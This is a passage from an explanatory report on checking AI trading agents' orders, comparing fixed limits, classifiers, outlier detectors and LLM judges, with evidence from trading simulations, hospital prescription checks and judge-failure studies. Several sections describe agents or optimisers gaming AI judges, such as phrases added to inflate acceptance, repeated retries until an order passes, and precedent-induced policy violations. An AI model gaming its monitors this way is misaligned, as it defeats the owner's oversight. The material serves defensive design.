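| Sonnet 5.5, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku 5.5, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The gate removed every self-match. In matched sessions, the 15% loss of two-way trading mentioned earlier was 3.2 lots for Sonnet. When buying, neither model triggered an alert, and the cap on total quantity took about five percentage points off the share of the order that Haiku completed.

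The reminder made self-matches rarer for Sonnet without clearly reducing its trading. Haiku had almost no self-matches to prevent, and it traded 2.8 lots less with the reminder. An owner who changes the model behind an agent therefore has to retest the prompt, while the gate blocks self-matches from any model.

### Alerts that a gate makes impossible

The self-match detector's counts in the table are zero because the gate rejects any order that would trade with the account's own orders, so they don't measure how well the models behaved. The log of rejected orders is more informative, since it includes Sonnet's 16 attempts to place such orders.

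Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for order sizes. Their gate accepts an order only if the trader's open orders on that side of the market, including the new one, total at most *m* times the market depth. One of their detectors raises an alert when a group of open orders totals at least *k* times the greatest depth recorded for any order in the group. If *m* is less than *k*, that alert can never occur:

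1. Take the last order in the group that the gate accepted. At that moment, the total was at most *m* times the current depth.
2. The current depth was no greater than the greatest depth recorded for the group, so the total was also at most *m* times that figure.
3. Afterwards, open orders can only shrink, as they trade or the trader cancels them.
4. The total therefore stays below *k* times the greatest depth.

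In the study, *m* was 2 and *k* was 3, so the researchers knew before trading began that this alert would not fire with the gate in place.

The same thing can happen in the example account. If the validator blocks orders above $10,000 and a monitoring program alerts the owner to executed orders above $15,000, the program never raises an alert, no matter how often the model proposes an extreme order. To learn how often the model errs, the owner has to count the orders the validator rejects.

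### Behaviour that the fixed rules missed

A classifier is more useful where no gate or rule covers the behaviour. In a separate test without language models, a search program found 24 manipulative trading patterns that the conduct rules would not flag. Nandi and colleagues ran each one in 100 new sessions and compared three detectors. The second detector in the table is a simple ratio of orders and cancellations to completed trades.

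| Detector | Patterns chosen to avoid the rules | Random patterns of the same family | Large legitimate trader | Other legitimate traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conduct rules | 0 of 2,400 | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,816 of 2,400 | 99 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Classifier with seven inputs | 2,400 of 2,400 | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 of 2,400 | 100 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 |

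The first column exaggerates the difference between the rules and the classifier. The search favoured patterns that raised no alerts under the rules, which pushed the rules' score towards zero, but it did not select patterns to evade the classifier. On random patterns, the rules caught only 64%, compared with the classifier's 100%.

The classifier also had the advantage of being trained on 600 sessions of random patterns from the same family, along with 50 sessions of legitimate trading. Its perfect score shows that it recognises behaviour similar to its training examples. It gave the most weight to a trait that all the manipulative patterns shared and the legitimate traders lacked, so it could score much lower on a different kind of manipulation.

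Its false alarms also fell unevenly across traders. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 5% of the legitimate training sessions would raise an alert. In the new sessions the overall rate was 3%, or 15 of 500, but all 15 false alarms came from one trader that frequently replaced its orders. About one in seven of that trader's sessions would have been flagged. An owner who buys a ready-made classifier could have the same problem if the agent trades more actively than the accounts in the training data.

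A classifier adds little to a fixed cap when a single order is extreme. When a model writes 2,000 shares instead of 20, the error isn't designed to evade a rule, and the cap blocks the order every time. The classifier is better at detecting patterns spread over many orders, each of which looks normal.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Even a small false-alarm rate can be a problem when errors are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is wrong, and a detector catches 95% of wrong orders while flagging 1% of correct ones. In a million orders:

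| | Wrong orders | Correct orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. Someone who checks them all will look at about 105 correct orders for every wrong one.

Whether that is too many depends on the number of orders. An agent that places 20 orders a day, or about 5,000 a year, would give its owner roughly one false alarm a week and one wrong order every two years. The owner could manage that many alarms, but after 50 false ones in a row would be tempted to approve the next without looking. A platform with a million orders a day would get about 10,000 false alarms a day.

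Catching more of the wrong orders would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught every wrong order, there would be 100 real alarms instead of 95, and still 9,999 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Showing that a detector meets that standard takes a lot of data. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. An owner would need about 30,000 correct orders without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01%.

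The same arithmetic applies to fixed rules. The $5,000 cap in the earlier example blocked 200 correct orders for every extra error it caught. The advantage of a cap is that its owner knows exactly which orders it will reject and can use past orders to estimate how many of those rejections will be false.

### What hospitals found

Hospitals have faced a similar choice in checking drug doses, where an error can be fatal. Traditional software compares each prescription with fixed rules, such as a maximum dose. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* describes two weaknesses of this approach. The rules catch only the errors they were written to catch, and for some patients, such as children, there may be too little reliable dosing information to write a rule. The software may also raise too many false alarms. Doctors often dismiss its alerts, and *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations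 Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites a review that found override rates from 46% to 96%.

*Better medicine through machine learning* describes a learned alternative, which works like the outlier detector above. It uses past records to estimate which prescriptions are likely for a particular kind of patient, and flags very improbable doses. It could therefore flag a dose for one patient that it would accept for another.

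*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) reports an early comparison of MedAware, a commercial learned system, with existing software, using outpatient records from 2009 to 2013 at two academic medical centres. MedAware raised 10,668 alerts, and the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of them. Reviewers checked a random sample of 300 alerts against patients' records and judged 79.7% clinically valid.

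The learned system therefore found many problems that the rules did not cover. This supports using it alongside the rules but not in place of them, because a count of its alerts does not include errors that only the rules would have caught.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel also compared MedAware with the hospital's older rule-based system. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware raised close to 100 times fewer alerts, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. Fewer alerts would make each one harder to ignore. But a system can also reduce its alerts by missing more errors, so the number of missed errors matters too.

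*Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. In systems that learned from unlabelled data, as outlier detectors do, often more than 75% of alerts were correct. However, the studies did not systematically measure how many errors the systems missed, which takes a lot of work because someone has to check the prescriptions that raised no alert.

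*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews prescriptions for blood thinners at three South Korean hospitals. It uses 44 rules about the patient, 1,129 rules about drug interactions, and a classifier trained on 75,200 past prescriptions. At least two pharmacists reviewed each of the 1,880 prescriptions in the tests, whether or not it had raised an alert.

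The system raised 522 alerts and caught all 120 prescriptions that needed a pharmacist to intervene. With only 120 such prescriptions, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. The other 402 alerts flagged 23% of the correct prescriptions, although the pharmacists considered most of these alerts worth a look.

A false-alarm rate of 23% was tolerable partly because 6% of the prescriptions were wrong. If only one prescription in 10,000 were wrong, the same rate would produce about 2,300 false alarms for each error. The hospital results support combining rules with a classifier, but the same settings would not suit a trading agent that rarely makes a gross mistake.

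The classifier also behaved differently across hospitals, contributing to 26% of alerts at the one where the researchers trained it and 39% at one of the others. Jeong and colleagues think the higher share came from missing laboratory results. A classifier trained on one agent's orders could similarly raise false alarms on another agent whose data has different gaps.

### AI judges and numeric limits

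The clearest test of AI judges on amounts comes from Mohammadi, who simulated a customer-service desk where each refund had to equal an authorised amount. He copied correct runs of the task and inserted one error into each copy, so every faulty run had a correct counterpart. In 50 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount.

| Check | Wrong refunds caught | All faults caught | Correct runs flagged |
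|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 50 of 50 | 67% | 0 of 100 |
| Judge with 14 billion parameters, checking each step | 50 of 50 | 86% | 0 of 100 |
| Judge with 8 billion parameters, checking each step | 50 of 50 | 99% | 100 of 100 |

The smallest judge had the best score for catching faults, but it also flagged every correct run. A judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score on faulty runs alone, so each faulty run needs to be paired with a correct version of the same run.

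The larger judge matched the fixed rules on wrong refunds. These errors were somewhat easier to spot in the test than they would be in practice, because the agent's closing message still gave the authorised amount, which contradicted the refund. When Mohammadi ran a real agent, in all 20 cases its closing message gave the amount it had actually refunded.

A judge's input can matter more than the choice of model. Mohammadi also tested the 14-billion-parameter model with only the customer's request and the closing message. When an error left that message unchanged, the judge flagged the faulty run exactly as often as the matching correct run, because the input was the same. Similarly, a judge of trading orders needs the order itself, not just the agent's summary of it.

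The judge also caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up an order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The rules did not cover this error and missed all 50. Mohammadi then wrote a rule requiring the steps in a fixed order, which caught all 50 but also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. The judge was much worse at spotting promises the agent had invented. It always flagged one of the four promises in the test, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

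Judges do worse when they have to supply the limit from memory. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five chatbots 100 prescriptions that contained known errors, including 94 in dosage or use. DeepSeek, which scored highest, found 79% of these 94, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, found 45%. The scores do not count false alarms. DeepSeek still missed 20 errors, some of which code could have caught by comparing the dose with a reference table. Newer models would probably find more, but there is still no reason to have them do that comparison from memory.

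Earlier decisions can also influence a judge. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), a small model can approve refunds up to a limit, and refunds above it need a manager's approval. The model first sees an over-limit refund with that approval, which it should allow, and later one without it. The correct precedent can lead the model to approve the second refund wrongly. Two larger models that reviewed the test cases recognised the violation every time, so the weakness does not affect every model. A cap in code applies the same limit regardless of earlier approvals.

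### How judges fail under pressure

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) lists eleven ways that automated evaluation failed over several months of use. The LLM judges scored code, contracts and the instructions given to other models, so the findings apply only indirectly to trading orders.

Some failures were plain misjudgements. One judge gave four out of five to a program that contained passwords and discarded every error message, and praised its error handling as defensive. Another marked an agent down for flagging an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon. These results suggest that a judge reviewing trades might recognise that an order is large and still accept a poor reason for it.

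Rewriting the judge's instructions did not help. Wahi compared the judge's scores for 54 collections of code with reference scores, most of which came from another model that he had adjusted to match expert ratings. The scores initially matched exactly in 46.3% of cases, and four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules never raised agreement above that level. It reached 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. The same judge had agreed with people in 80% of cases on the 15 collections used to tune it, so testing a judge on familiar cases can greatly overstate its accuracy.

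Other failures appeared when a program was optimized to earn a higher score. In one case, the program learned which phrases raised the judge's acceptance rate and added them to an agent's explanations. The share of explanations accepted rose from 23% to 80%, though the agent had not become better at finding problems. *PROBE* (2026) describes something similar in a model trained to provoke rule-breaking by other agents. During training, the number of cases that an AI judge flagged as changes made without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed test confirmed none of them.

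A trading agent can put the same kind of pressure on a judge without any training. If the judge explains each rejection and the agent may try again, the agent can change its explanation until the judge accepts the order. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a bad order on each independent attempt, the order has a 14% chance of getting through within three attempts. The chance could be higher if the agent learns from each objection, or lower if the judge keeps rejecting the order for the same sound reason.

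A simpler danger is that the code can't read the judge's verdict. In one of Wahi's systems, a faulty edit replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder, so its replies no longer contained scores. The surrounding code filled in three out of five each time. That default happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores, so the system selected the broken version as an improvement. Code that reads a judge's verdict on an order should refuse the order unless the verdict is a clear acceptance.

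Despite these weaknesses, learned classifiers can catch errors that no fixed rule would. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested rules and judges on agents' commands and cloud operations. In most cases, the danger depended on the action's purpose or destination. For example, the same command can send routine diagnostics to a company's own server or stolen data to someone else's. Fixed rules were right in 48% of cases, while four judges were right in 84% to 85%. Yang then added more rules, which raised the rules' accuracy to 56% but did not improve it in three categories that depend on intent. Order sizes are at the opposite extreme, because a dollar limit fully defines the danger.

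### Comparing the options

Fixed rules are also much faster and cheaper to run than judges. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a language model checks every action that changes a record. It made 347 extra model calls in 250 customer-service conversations and increased the average running time by 74%. Their own rules took microseconds and needed no model calls. A delay of a few seconds could leave an agent that quotes prices every second with outdated orders, though it hardly matters for one that trades once an hour.

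| | Fixed rule | Statistical classifier | Outlier detector | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Blocks every order over the limit if its inputs are true | Usually none for a particular order size | Firm only if it reduces to a fixed range | None |
| New kinds of error | Misses them unless they break an existing limit | Catches those that resemble its training examples | Catches those with unusual values | Catches some, but unpredictably |
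| Context | Only the fields named in the rule | Only its chosen numeric inputs | The account's past behaviour | Requests, news and explanations |
| Manipulation | False inputs, or orders kept under the limit | False inputs or training data | Gradual growth that shifts the usual range | Persuasive text as well as false inputs |
| Speed | Microseconds | Usually a short calculation | Usually a short calculation | Often seconds |
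| Main cost | Writing and updating rules | Collecting labelled examples | Collecting past orders and refitting | A model call for each check |
| Audit | Read the rule and rerun it | Rerun it; the formula explains little | Compare the order with the usual range | Read its explanation, which may not be the real reason |

Retraining a classifier or refitting an outlier detector changes a limit, even though nobody edits a number. The owner should control it like any other limit change, by keeping the old version, testing the new one on orders with known verdicts, and preventing the agent from starting the process.

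*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the accuracy a check needs depends on its purpose. The researchers used a judge to score agents on the benchmark's 580 tasks, and it agreed with people on 56 of 60 sampled cases. That may be accurate enough for comparing average scores, but a judge that was wrong as often about whether to block orders would stop hundreds of correct ones for each real error. The researchers' checks on agents' tool calls, which they describe as rule-based, repaired 19.9% of failures and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

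### Letting a judge reject but never approve

An owner can combine the two by giving them unequal powers. The fixed rules run first, and the judge sees only orders that have passed them. It can raise an objection, but it can't reverse a rejection:

```
require fixed_rules_pass(order, account)
verdict = judge(order, owner_request)
if verdict != "accept":
    require owner_approves(order)
send(order)
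```

The judge cannot override the $10,000 cap, so a $300,000 order is rejected however badly the judge performs. If the judge could override the cap and wrongly approved one oversized order in 20, those orders would reach the broker. If a correct order exceeds the cap, the owner can raise the cap for that order.

Wahi uses the same arrangement for changes to an agent's instructions. A change must pass fixed checks before a judge sees it, and the judge cannot override a failure. In roughly 50 rounds of changes, the fixed checks and later tests stopped or reversed 13. Six of these had lowered the agent's measured performance, which no one could have known in advance from reading the changes.

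Jeong and colleagues combine their rules and classifier into a single risk score for each prescription. If any rule flags the prescription, the score is 1, the maximum. Otherwise, the score is the classifier's probability. The classifier can therefore add alerts but cannot cancel a rule's alert.

With this design, the combined check misses only errors that both parts miss. If the judge catches 60% of the wrong orders that pass the rules, the other 40% still get through. However, false rejections add up. If the rules reject 0.5% of correct orders and the judge objects to 1% of the rest, the combined check delays or blocks about 1.5% of correct orders.

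Yang's results show that whether a judge adds false alarms depends on when its verdict counts. In an earlier version of the system, the judge checked every action, and false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. In the newer version, the judge's verdict counts only when its confidence is high. On 630 test actions, this lowered the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.1% to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. Yang also reports that the system never blocked a harmless action outright in a replay of 45,000. As with the silent detectors in TradeGauntlet, much of this result comes from the design, because the system can only warn or request a review when the judge flags an action.

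The owner can also reduce false alarms by using the judge to check only larger orders. Suppose the million orders in the earlier example, 100 of them wrong, have already passed the fixed rules. If half of the wrong orders but only 2% of the correct ones exceed the $5,000 soft limit, checking only the orders above that limit gives about 200 false alarms instead of 9,999, and about one alarm in five is real. The judge then catches about 48 errors instead of 95, but the additional errors it misses are in smaller orders and cost less.

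The software should send the parsed order and the owner's request directly to the judge. Leaving out the agent's explanation removes the easiest way to influence the verdict, but it also hides any mistake in the agent's reasoning. A limit of one retry per order would stop the agent from repeatedly trying new explanations. Orders that reduce risk, such as selling shares the account owns, can skip the judge so that a slow or mistaken verdict does not keep the owner from getting out of a falling position.

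Someone also has to decide which rules belong in code and which need a judge. "Total exposure must stay below $50,000" can be checked with arithmetic, while "the position must suit a cautious investor" requires judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four language models to sort conditions into these two groups. Of 231 conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and FINRA guidance, GPT-4o assigned 41 to code and Llama assigned 145. When the models sorted the rules of a working AI agent, all four assigned too many to code. GPT-4o did so for 71% of the conditions that needed judgement, according to reference answers supplied by another model. These mistakes are hard to notice because the code checks something simpler and reports that the rule is satisfied. An owner with a dozen rules can sort them by hand.

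Learned classifiers can also help people deal with soft warnings. Citigroup's trader had 711 of them in one window, and a classifier could have put the most unusual first without removing any or changing a hard limit.

Finally, a judge's verdicts can be used to create new fixed rules. In Yang's system, code turns some of the verdicts into rules for commands that are always dangerous. In a simulated stream of actions, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%. For a trading agent, the judge might repeatedly flag orders placed just before a company reports its results. The owner could then write a rule banning such orders, test it on past trades, and add it to the validator.
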